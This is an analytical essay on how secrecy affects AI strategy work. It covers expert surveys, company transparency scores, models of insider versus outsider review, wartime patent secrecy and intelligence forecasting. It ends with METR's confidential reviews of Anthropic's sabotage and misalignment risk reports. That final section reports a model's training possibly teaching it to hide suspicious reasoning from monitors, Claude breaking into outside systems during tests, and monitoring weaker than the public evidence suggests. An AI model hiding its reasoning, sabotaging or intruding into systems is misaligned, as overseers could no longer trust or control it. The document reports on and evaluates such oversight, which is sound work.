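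The sample may exaggerate the division because the interviewer chose people partly for their variety of opinion. Everyone interviewed took the risk of an existential catastrophe at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from MIRI was available, which is a serious gap in a study of unwritten views because MIRI had kept much of its research private. Not every subject came up in every interview, so the other eight people shouldn't be counted as either accepting or rejecting the takeover story.

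Even a random sample of 17 experts would give only a rough answer. If seven said they held an important view about strategy that they had never published, the share would be 41 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 18 to 67 per cent. That share also wouldn't measure how much each expert was holding back, which could range from a single doubt to a whole plan.

Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, went to 229 people the think tank believed knew the subject well and received 107 responses in October and November 2022. It asked directly about strategy, including each person's "theory of victory", meaning their main plan for how humanity could manage the arrival of advanced AI with lasting good results, and how they would feel about money going to each of 53 narrower goals.

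Rethink Priorities required readers to request access to a summary of the results and follow a policy on sharing it, although it expected to approve every request. At least two training programmes put the report on their reading lists. A determined critic could therefore have read the results, but arguing about them in public was harder because the critic couldn't assume that other readers had seen the same document.

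The survey can't provide the missing percentage either. The questions described in its announcement were about what people thought, not how much of their thinking they had published, and the 122 people who didn't respond may have been more guarded than those who did. Such restrictions also aren't universal. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues reported overwhelming support among 51 experts for many safety practices, such as outside audits of AI models, and published the complete results. Their subject may have been less sensitive, since endorsing audits openly is easier than saying which plan for the world deserves funding.

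### Scoring the companies

Companies' disclosures are easier to count. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators and found an average of about 41, down from 58 the year before. That average depends on which indicators the researchers chose, so it doesn't mean that 59 per cent of what these companies do is hidden.

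The indicators also mostly cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, the model itself, and how people use it after release, rather than strategy. Some come close to strategy, such as those on how a company allocates its computing power, which could help outsiders check a promise like OpenAI's to devote 20 per cent of its computing power to controlling superintelligent AI. But a company could score very well without explaining whether it would ever pause, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't measure how much of its strategy outsiders can see.

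Part of the fall from 58 to 41 comes from changes in the index, which used new indicators and covered some companies for the first time, including xAI, with a score of 14. But some companies also became more secretive. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it didn't in 2025.

The 2024 edition is more informative about hidden material because the researchers asked companies to submit reports, rather than relying on what was already public. Wan and colleagues report that the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. A request and the prospect of a better score were enough to get them to release it. Some of it was trivial, such as confirmation that a company had used no human labour to create training data. Still, asking companies for their strategy memos in the same way might show how many are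 private merely out of habit. Companies would probably release less in this case, since a memo about risking catastrophe is more embarrassing than data on electricity use.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looks at planning more directly. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including "existential safety", or readiness for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In that area, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F.

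One of the four indicators behind these grades is whether a company has published a credible and detailed strategy. The institute wanted to see, among other things, clear criteria for halting development and ways to stop insiders from using a superintelligent system to seize political power. It found no explicit strategy for controlling such AI at any of the nine companies. The standard is demanding, since Google's long 2025 safety plan didn't meet it.

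The institute says the top three companies outscored the others only because they had done more relevant research and given more support to outside researchers. It counted 114 publications on reducing extreme risks that the three companies released between 2023 and May 2026. Outsiders can therefore read a lot of these companies' technical research without finding the overall plan it is meant to serve.

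A bad grade could mean that a company has a good plan it won't publish, a bad plan or no plan at all. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor strategy. It asked the companies whether they had a plan to keep the advanced AI they were building controllable, safe and beneficial. OpenAI and Meta said they had published one, while Anthropic and Z.ai answered "Yes, internally". Z.ai explained that the field was developing fast and solutions were still uncertain, which would justify calling a plan provisional but not withholding it. Anthropic's answer is hard to interpret because, when asked why its plan was unpublished, it linked to a public compliance framework.

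The published responses include no answer to this question from Google DeepMind, and the other four companies didn't return the survey. If Anthropic and Z.ai meant the answers they chose, between two and seven of the nine companies (22 to 78 per cent) have an unpublished plan, depending on how many of the five without answers have one. OpenAI and Meta may also have internal plans that go well beyond what they have published.

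The index also misses some public strategy work. For this indicator, the institute ignored documents that mainly recommend what others, such as governments, should do. A company would get little credit for proposing an international pause, though the proposal is clearly AI strategy work.

### What a finished paper leaves out

None of these measures shows how much is missing from a strategy paper that an author does publish. Suppose a draft draws 100 private comments, and a quarter of them shape the text. The author then posts the paper, which draws 10 public comments. These numbers are invented, although the ratio of ten to one matches Wei Dai's impression of private drafts. The number of comments that leave no trace is

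100 − 25 = 75.

Only 10 of the 110 comments, or about 9 per cent, are public. If each comment raised a separate point, readers never see 75 of the objections or considerations in the 100 private comments. They see the effect of the other 25, but usually can't tell which sentences an objection changed or what the author believed before.

The loss is smaller if many of the private comments fixed typos or repeated each other. But if only one in five of the 75 made a distinct and serious point, outsiders would still miss 15 such points, more than the public discussion could contain if each public comment made one. Public critics might rediscover a few of the missing points.

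The author may have had good reasons to reject all 15. But readers see a confident conclusion followed by ten mild comments, and they would see the same thing if three experts had privately told the author that a central assumption was false.

### Three quantities that people confuse

People who say that much AI strategy work is hidden may mean that many documents are never published, that published documents omit many of the reasons, or that no independent person has checked the reasoning. An organisation can improve on one of these while getting worse on another.

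Suppose a research group writes 40 strategy memos in a year and publishes 10. A reviewer whom the group didn't choose reads 15 of the other 30 in confidence, and only four of the published memos attract a serious critic. Independent people have then checked 19 memos and left 21 unchecked. The next year the group writes another 40, publishes them all and ends the confidential review. If critics again examine four in every ten published memos, they check 16. The unpublished share has fallen from 75 per cent to zero, but the number of unchecked memos has risen from 21 to 24.

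The distinction matters more as companies disclose more in private. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure, which it argues can't create the trust that public disclosure does. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some outside evaluators, including government institutes in the United States and Britain, prefer to keep their full findings private. These examples concern AI models and their effects, but a competent outsider could likewise have read an unpublished strategy memo.

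A company or funder could keep a register of its internal strategy memos and publish an annual count of the unpublished ones, sorted by the main motive for withholding each. Outsiders would learn little from a total of 60 unpublished memos. If they also knew that the organisation had withheld six as dangerous and 14 for commercial or legal reasons, and had never finished the other 40, they could conclude that it could probably release most of them without much harm. Someone independent would need to check a random sample, because the organisation would otherwise be judging its own motives. Staff might also respond to the register by writing fewer memos.

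Without a register, former employees could make a rough estimate using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one former employee remembers 30 internal strategy memos, another remembers 20, and six are on both lists. The second person's list contains a fifth of the first person's memos (6 out of 30), so if the lists are independent it should also contain about a fifth of all the memos. The estimated total is

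20 ÷ (6 ÷ 30) = 100.

The true number would probably be higher, because both people are likely to remember the most famous memos, which makes the overlap between their lists too large. They would also need a confidentiality agreement that allowed them to compare titles.

Measuring how much reasoning goes unpublished requires access to drafts. A researcher could pick 50 published strategy papers at random, ask the authors and commenters for permission to read the private comments, and count the distinct objections. The researcher would then record whether each objection changed the paper, was answered in it or was left out. Many of the comments probably still exist in old Google Docs. Authors with something embarrassing in their drafts would be the most likely to refuse, so the researcher should report how many did. The study would also miss objections made by phone.

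A record of who reviewed each major decision would help show how much reasoning goes unchecked. It would also note who chose the reviewers, whether they depended on the organisation for money or work, how much of the argument they saw and whether they were free to publish their disagreement. An organisation could publish totals from this record without revealing the contents of any memo.

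## What secrecy does to the quality of reasoning

A strategy memo that no outsider has read may still be right. Secrecy makes its reasoning worse only if outsiders would have noticed something that insiders missed and the author would have listened. How often that happens depends on how many errors a typical reader catches and how often insiders miss the same errors as each other.

### Errors that insiders share

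Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reviewer of a memo has a 20 per cent chance of catching any error they are able to see. Suppose also that 30 per cent of the errors lie in a blind spot that everyone inside the organisation shares, such as a common belief about how governments behave. After five insiders have read the memo, the share of errors still standing is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 53 per cent.

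After twenty insiders it is about 31 per cent, and it can't fall below 30 per cent however many more colleagues read the memo. If three independent outsiders who can see every error join the original five insiders, the share is

(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8⁵) × 0.8³ ≈ 27 per cent.

Three outsiders therefore help slightly more than fifteen extra insiders. The model assumes that reviewers work independently, that all visible errors are equally easy to spot, that the author fixes every error reviewers find, and that no reviewer's advice introduces a new mistake. It also gives every error the same weight.

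In medical research, it is realistic to expect a reviewer to catch 20 per cent of a paper's errors. *Keep calm and carry on*, a paper on academic publishing, describes an experiment in which researchers planted nine major errors in papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. The average reviewer found between 2.58 and 3 of the nine, or roughly 30 per cent. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites another study, in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. Someone reading a memo about whether to slow AI development may catch a smaller share of its errors, because they lack the standard methods that medical reviewers can compare a paper with.

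The best evidence that outsiders see different errors comes from software. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, studied more than 31,000 reports of security flaws in Firefox and in Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser. Both projects pay outsiders for the flaws they find, and in both, outsiders reported significantly different kinds of flaw from in-house teams. In-house staff at Chromium most often reported code that accessed memory outside its allotted area, while outsiders most often reported code that used memory the program had already released.

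Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, found something similar in 35 programmes that pay researchers for finding bugs. Each researcher could expect to find only a limited number in any one programme, so the programmes depended on attracting new people.

These studies support the idea of a blind spot but don't measure its size, because the in-house teams might eventually have found the outsiders' bugs. It is also easier to prove that a browser has a flaw than that a strategy does. An outsider can prove a browser flaw by triggering a crash, but has no similar way to prove that a memo overestimated how likely a government was to keep a treaty.

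Outsiders may also understand less than insiders. If each of the three catches only 10 per cent of errors, 39 per cent survive instead of 27. The result is the same if they are as good as insiders but the author wrongly dismisses half of their correct objections. Adding three more insiders would leave 42 per cent, so outsiders are the better choice as long as they catch more than about 8 per cent each. But if the author picks outsiders who share the insiders' blind spot, they are no better than three more insiders.

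### Rediscovering known ideas

An AI alignment researcher who had once accepted strict secrecy about hazardous ideas argued in 2023 that such secrecy should be rare. The researcher had often heard people call an idea extremely dangerous, then learned what it was and recognised it as one that had been in the public literature for years, with mixed results.

Someone who has decided not to pursue an idea has little reason to take days to find out whether it is new. A search might not settle the question anyway, because researchers seldom publish failures, and an idea that several students have tried and dropped can look new.

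Leaving ideas untested also distorts people's sense of how common dangerous ideas are. Suppose a researcher has 20 ideas that would be powerful if they worked, but only one of them would work. Testing them all would produce 19 failures, which are a good reason to be sceptical about the next idea. If the researcher instead keeps all 20 secret and untested, it is easy to believe that every one of them is dangerous.

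This account comes from one researcher's experience, and the sample may be biased because the ideas people were willing to share may have been the ones least worth hiding. The researcher also accepted that a completely new technique for training AI a hundred times faster should generally stay secret.

When someone reports a software flaw that another person has already reported, the project's staff mark the report as a duplicate. In the data that Atefi and colleagues collected, duplicates made up about 15 per cent of valid reports for Chromium and 21 per cent for Firefox. Nobody marks duplicates among private strategy memos, so two groups can spend months on the same plan without knowing it. If they did know, the duplication would have some value, because a conclusion is better supported when two groups reach it independently.

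Publishing prevents rediscovery only if people also read each other's work. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour) don't engage seriously with mainstream conferences and so tend to reinvent existing methods.

### Deference to people with access

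When only a few people know the reasons for a plan, everyone else has to decide whether to trust them. This has become a problem in the biosecurity wing of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. One critic there wrote that junior members defer to senior ones without fully understanding their reasons. Even senior people disagree about what is too hazardous to discuss, and explaining why a topic is hazardous may spread the hazard. A researcher who commented on the critic's draft said that newcomers fixate on a short list of approved projects, such as protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light.

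The critic also gave an example of advice whose reasons advocates can't easily show. Some of them want governments to stockpile high-quality protective equipment. Powered respirators for 1 per cent of the world's population would cost

80 million × $500 = $40 billion,

before storage, and they last only about five years. A finance minister would reasonably ask what kind of pandemic could justify spending $8 billion a year on this. A good answer would have to describe new biological threats in detail, which is exactly what the advocates think they shouldn't do. They may be right about the danger and the respirators, but the minister can't distinguish them from people who are wrong about both.

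The critic drew on experience, including remarks from a few unnamed colleagues, and did not measure anything. In reply, a biosecurity grantmaker agreed that the field was too opaque but thought information hazards were only one cause. The grantmaker thought that relationships with donors, concern about public relations and lack of time also kept people quiet, and that these were easier to fix.

AI strategists could face the same problem as the respirator advocates. An adviser who urges a government to prepare to halt AI training may be relying on a forecast that can't be shared because it reveals a promising technique. Officials would then have to accept the advice on trust or ignore it.

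Experiments show that secrecy can make information seem better than it is. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three such experiments on American foreign policy. *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, quotes a description of one. Participants read two real government papers from 1995 that took opposite sides on whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between other countries. The researchers told them that one paper had been classified and the other had always been public, but assigned these labels at random. Most participants thought the "classified" paper was more accurate and better reasoned, whichever one it was. In another experiment, people judged others' decisions more favorably when the decisions were based on secret information.

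Because the labels were random, the difference can't have come from the papers. Nobody has shown that AI strategists react the same way, and strategists know more about their subject than the average participant probably knew about fighter jets. But the participants could read both papers, while someone who hears that a company has secret reasons for its strategy has only the label to go on.

Professionals may be affected too. The National Intelligence University (2023), which teaches American intelligence staff, says the intelligence agencies strongly prefer classified sources to open ones, sometimes at the expense of accuracy.

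Deference also weakens review inside an organisation. If three of the five insiders in the model accept the judgement of the other two, the organisation can still truthfully say that five people approved the memo, but only two have checked it, and the share of errors that survive rises from 53 to 75 per cent.

### Claims of danger that nobody can test

The alignment researcher objected mainly that secrecy cuts people off from criticism, so they misjudge their own ideas. Status makes the problem worse, because people who say they have a hazardous idea imply that they are clever enough to have thought of it and responsible enough to hide it. If the idea stays hidden, nobody can show that it is false or dull, so they risk very little by exaggerating. The researcher mostly assumed that people exaggerate in good faith. But a leader could use a supposed hazard to avoid explaining a decision, or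 to stop colleagues from comparing notes about the leader's behaviour.

The researcher wanted people to call an idea hazardous only if they had strong evidence that it worked on real systems at scale and would advance AI more than a typical paper at a leading conference. The idea also had to be unfamiliar to the field and of no particular use for safety. This standard is sensible for a training technique, although someone has to build the technique to test it. It doesn't suit strategy, which nobody can test at scale. Taken literally, the standard would allow analysts to publish almost any strategy memo, including one an opponent could use to avoid inspections.

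A second opinion is a more practical test. The American patent office used one during the Second World War, when it could order inventors to keep their inventions secret. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) describes how patent examiners sent applications they thought were sensitive to technical staff from four government agencies, where one agency's recommendation was enough to make an application secret. Among applications that eventually became patents, the agencies chose secrecy for only about 25 per cent of those they evaluated in 1941 and 40 per cent in 1945. For most of these applications, then, no agency shared the examiner's concern strongly enough to recommend secrecy.

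Lifting an order was harder because all four agencies had to agree, which took two to six months. An official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave the order in place. One agency's records show that only 311 of 4,837 orders were lifted individually. Another agency reviewed its 1,700 cases in 1944 and got nearly all of them released by September 1945, when the war was over.

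In AI strategy, the author often acts as both examiner and reviewing agency. If independent reviewers agreed with authors no more often than the wartime agencies agreed with examiners, they would reject most claims of hazard. Authors may also be more prone to exaggerate than patent examiners, who had no status to gain by calling someone else's invention dangerous.

### What wartime secrecy did to later inventions

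Gross also measured how the orders affected innovation. The patent office issued about 11,200 of them, on inventions such as radar, codes and synthetic rubber, and on 30 November 1945 it cancelled nearly all that were still in force. An invention from 1940 could therefore stay secret for five years, but one from mid-1945 for only a few months. Gross used this difference to estimate the effect of longer secrecy, comparing secret patents with others of the same type from the same year. This method matters because the government chose to hide important inventions, which people would have cited more often anyway.

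Among patents whose owners had no wartime research contract with the government, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited later than secret patents filed in 1940. Patents that the agencies had evaluated but not made secret showed no such pattern. The difference came from inventions filed three or four years after the original and then faded, which suggests that a generation of follow-up work was lost but the original inventions were not permanently forgotten. Official citation records began only in 1947, so Gross also traced new technical words from patent titles and found similar results.

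Gross found no detectable effect for firms with wartime research contracts. Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with people they vouched for, which may have kept follow-up work going. Having the government as a customer may also have done so, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

Secrecy did achieve its purpose. New words from the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in other patents and in books only from 1945, when the government lifted the secrecy orders.

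The study is good evidence that secrecy can slow the growth of knowledge, but weaker evidence that it makes reasoning worse. It counts later inventions, not mistakes. The orders also suspended patent rights, so some firms may have changed direction because they lost money, not because they lacked information. Small firms without a government customer were especially likely to abandon the affected technologies, and the effects lasted until at least 1960.

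A strategy memo probably depends more on criticism than an invention does, because engineers can find out whether a radar set works without showing rivals the design. On the other hand, outsiders can more easily come up with an argument for pausing AI on their own than a radar set. The delay is the most worrying part of the comparison. Chemists could catch up on synthetic rubber after the war, but if a critic finds a mistake in an AI strategy four years late, governments and companies may have already acted on it.

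### Forecasts with and without secret information

Secrecy might do little harm if insiders knew so much that outsiders had nothing to add. Seth Goldstein and colleagues at IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, compared forecasts by intelligence analysts with those of public volunteers from the Good Judgment Project, one of five teams in a forecasting contest that IARPA ran. The analysts, who could use classified information, traded in an internal prediction market, where people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the forecast.

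Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, report that the project's best method was 34.7 per cent more accurate than the analysts' market on 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. The study measured accuracy by the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened. Someone who gives a 60 per cent chance to events that all occur scores 0.4² = 0.16. A 34.7 per cent improvement lowers that to 0.104, about the score for giving each event a 68 per cent chance.

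Much of the volunteers' lead came from the statistical method used to combine their forecasts, so the result is weaker evidence against the value of secret information than it sounds. This method gave more weight to volunteers with good records and then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100 per cent. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022; the first name is a forum username) points out that when the volunteers used a prediction market too, they did about as well as the analysts. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Goldstein and colleagues also chose the winning method after seeing the results, although several other methods came within 2 per cent of it.

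A commenter who had co-written a paper on government forecasting added that classified markets have few participants, which makes their prices less reliable. Analysts may also have been forecasting outside their specialities; an expert on the Horn of Africa, for example, might have been guessing the price of the rouble.

The safest conclusion is that access to secrets gave the analysts no clear advantage when both they and the volunteers used markets. This is still surprising, and should make people less willing to assume that insiders know best. But the questions concerned events that would soon be settled, many probably in the news. Staff at an AI company may learn more about the next two years from its unreleased models than the analysts learned about theirs from classified cables. The volunteers also didn't criticise the analysts' reasoning, so the study compares access to information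 and provides little evidence about the value of outside objections.

Another study kept access to secret information roughly constant by comparing the same internal market with traditional intelligence reports. Five analysts who had not worked on the reports read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. The market was significantly more accurate, and *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* found that reading the reports did not, on average, improve the readers' own forecasts. Mandel (2019) disputed the conclusion in *Too soon to tell*. According to technicalities and Yagudin, one problem was that the readers' accuracy in interpreting the reports closely matched that of their personal forecasts, so the study may have measured the readers' forecasting ability more than the reports' accuracy. If the original result is right, an organisation can improve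 its forecasts by combining people's judgements better, without letting anyone new see its secrets.

The closest comparison that covers AI is a 2022 forecasting tournament that did not involve secrecy. In it, 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that on 38 questions settled by mid-2025, specialists did about as well overall as generalists with strong forecasting records. This makes it more plausible that outsiders who know less could still be useful critics, although predicting events is a different skill from finding mistakes in a plan.

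### The limits of public criticism

Privacy has benefits that the model leaves out. MIRI's researchers said they thought more freely in private, and defenders of private drafts argue that chosen readers give better criticism than strangers. If opening a discussion to the public makes two of the five insiders stop raising objections but brings in three good outsiders, 34 per cent of errors remain, compared with 53 per cent when five candid insiders work alone. If no outsiders join, 66 per cent remain. Keeping the drafts private and publishing only the finished memo avoids this risk.

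Some empirical evidence supports choosing critics carefully. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) used data from a multi-year forecasting competition and found that small, elite crowds beat larger, less select ones. A strategist who wants to copy this needs a way to identify good critics. Forecasters can be judged by their scores, but strategists mostly have to judge the people who comment on their drafts by reputation, and a strategist's friends may have gained their reputations by agreeing with the strategist.

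Public critics can also be hostile or uninterested in the details. According to Transformer, most academics until recently dismissed researchers worried about existential risks from AI as a fringe group. One professor in the article compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. If those academics had read a strategy memo ten years ago, many would probably have rejected its premise without checking the steps that followed. Their rejection would have been useful if the premise was wrong, but it wouldn't have helped an author who wanted to know whether the plan would work.

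Formal review is unpaid and slow, and Transformer reports that overworked computer scientists increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Online forums are quicker, and the same article praises the detailed, good-faith discussions on LessWrong, but many participants share the assumptions that an outsider might question.

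Even able critics may concentrate on the wrong errors. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium flaws that attackers had actually exploited. All 37 affected versions in general use, compared with 79 per cent of the flaws that outsiders reported, and they were more often of high severity. The numbers are small, but critics of a strategy memo could easily go wrong in the same way. They may spend three pages on a misleading graph without discussing whether the company would really stop when it said it would.

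And critics may not come at all. In the bug programmes that Maillart and colleagues studied, discoveries surged after each launch and then declined roughly in proportion to 1/t⁰·⁴, where t is the time since launch. By that formula, the rate in week 16 is about a third of the rate in week one. Researchers moved on to new programmes even though bugs found later paid more on average. Most strategy papers offer critics no payment, so they have even less reason to return to an old one. If a published memo has a one in five chance of attracting the model's three outsiders, the expected share of surviving errors is

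0.2 × 27 + 0.8 × 53 ≈ 48 per cent,

which is only slightly better than keeping it private.

Criticism can also mislead the people who rely on it. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, found that many people in American intelligence would rather review their analyses critically than score them against events. They argued that experts who learn only from such reviews often draw lessons that measurement shows to be wrong. Strategists are especially at risk of this because they can score little besides their forecasts.

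A mistaken account of the study by Goldstein and colleagues stayed in print for about five years, even though the project's data were online for anyone to check. A 2017 article said the study had found that superforecasters, the project's name for its top 2 per cent of volunteers, beat intelligence analysts by about 30 per cent. technicalities and Yagudin repeated the claim in a March 2022 post. The next day a reader objected that the winning method had combined a few dozen superforecasters with thousands of ordinary volunteers. Yagudin replied that the 2017 authors, whose research had introduced the term "superforecaster", were more authoritative. After the reader checked again and insisted, technicalities and Yagudin corrected their summary, and within about a week the company confirmed that the study had not tested superforecasters separately.

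## Outside reviewers with confidential access

A company that won't publish its reasoning can still show it to an outsider in a confidential review. METR, the nonprofit whose measurements the *AI 2027* forecasters used, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports this way since 2025. The reviews cover models rather than strategy, but METR has described its procedure in enough detail to show how the method works and where it fails.

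### What METR receives and asks

The first review was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic's report argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own against people's interests. On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft of the report and showed which parts it planned to redact. The team also received a draft review by an internal Anthropic group, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's danger thresholds, and it could question staff in a shared chat channel.

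METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. Another was that Anthropic had shared everything it knew of that researchers would consider essential. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why. METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, but METR could not publish them.

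As a further test, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, who said nothing substantially inconsistent with the checklist. One interview is a weak test of a company's honesty, but a company that expects more interviews has a reason to answer carefully.

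METR's questions changed the report. Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Such pressure can teach a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of text that people read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR's list of criticisms shrank from 23 in an earlier draft to 12 in the final version, including some new ones. METR could not verify everything, and had to rely on Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

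Preparing for a review can uncover problems before the reviewer has read anything. After searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 three cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR noticed that the search had missed a set containing a fourth case.

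### Settling the redactions

Anthropic decides what to remove from the public version of a risk report, and METR comments on the decision. METR considers how much the company removed, whether its stated reasons are right, and whether the redactions fairly balance the company's interests and the public's. It also considers whether any removed passage is relevant to METR's own disagreements with the report.

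In 2025 the redactions were small, and METR agreed that they prevented misuse or protected commercial secrets. It confirmed that the public version marked every redaction where it occurred. METR asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted evidence about how Opus 4 differed from an older model. Anthropic kept the figures secret but told readers what kind of estimate it had given METR.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the later model Claude Opus 4.6, examined five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. METR thought that none of the five passages would have taught the public much about the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside. METR had to read the redacted passages to make these small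 corrections.

The procedure covers only what a company writes in the report and then redacts. If Anthropic leaves a fact out from the start, no redaction shows that it is missing. METR learned many such facts in private correspondence and did not review whether Anthropic should have published them.

### What readers learn

METR works under a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic reads each review before publication. Anthropic asked for no changes to the first one. For the March and May 2026 reviews, Anthropic could redact secrets or veto publication. It vetoed neither review, and the only change in March was that METR reworded one minor criticism that revealed too much about the model's training. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if it had never appeared. METR said it wanted to limit companies to redactions in future.

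The March review marks the criticisms that METR dropped or softened because of a private answer. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models had. METR criticised Anthropic for not investigating why, then withdrew the point when Anthropic explained the cause in private. Readers know that the explanation satisfied METR, but not what it was.

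Private evidence could also make METR more suspicious. Anthropic admitted that flaws in one experiment had probably exaggerated a worrying ability. METR then worried slightly less about the ability, but slightly more that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes.

When Anthropic revised its report in response to the criticism, METR reviewed the new version too and published both reviews. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the review of the original. Because both reviews were public, outsiders could see that the revisions had dealt with two significant criticisms and six minor ones. They can't see such changes in most private drafts.

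### Five reviews in thirteen months

METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports three more times in 2026. In May, it returned to Opus 4.6 in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October, and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) followed on 5 November. Both examined Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026).

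| Published | Subject | METR's access | Verdict | Revisions and redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal documents, written answers, one interview | Risk is low | Anthropic revised the report before releasing it |
| 12 March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Full report, an internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Risk is very low but not negligible; several supporting claims are weak | Anthropic revised the report; METR reworded one criticism |
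| 8 May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Private supplement, survey questions, evidence from the March review | Risk is very low, but the report's evidence is inadequate | METR expected Anthropic to correct a survey result; no redactions |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment in Anthropic's models as of July 2026 | The internal risk report only | Risk is probably low, mainly because the models' abilities are limited | METR made minor changes to its own review; no redactions |
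| 5 November 2026 | Automated research by the July 2026 models | Private risk report and extensive internal data | Risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold | Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in a companion assessment |

In the report that METR reviewed in May, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating its researchers' work. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The lowest answer available was that the model was "unlikely" (defined as a chance below 50 per cent) to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Someone who put the chance at 1 per cent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 49 per cent, so even 16 such answers can't show that a risk is very low.

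Five of the 16 participants had first given a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. When METR looked again, it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. This corrected both Anthropic's report and METR's own March review, which had said that all five changed their answers.

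METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but for different reasons. METR had run its own tests of the model, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. If METR had published only its verdict, readers would have taken it as support for an argument that METR thought inadequate and that Anthropic might use again for a more capable model.

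The October reviewers had much less access and reached a less reassuring conclusion. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason will no longer hold as the models improve. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

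The reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report. These led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic removed nothing from their review, so readers got this warning but can't tell how much weaker the monitoring is. In 2025 METR had found that the redactions did little to mislead the public. The October review is good evidence that redactions can sometimes mislead more than that, and that the withheld material can be less flattering than what is published.

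The November review came from a much larger project. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of 2.5 full-time METR staff more than eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

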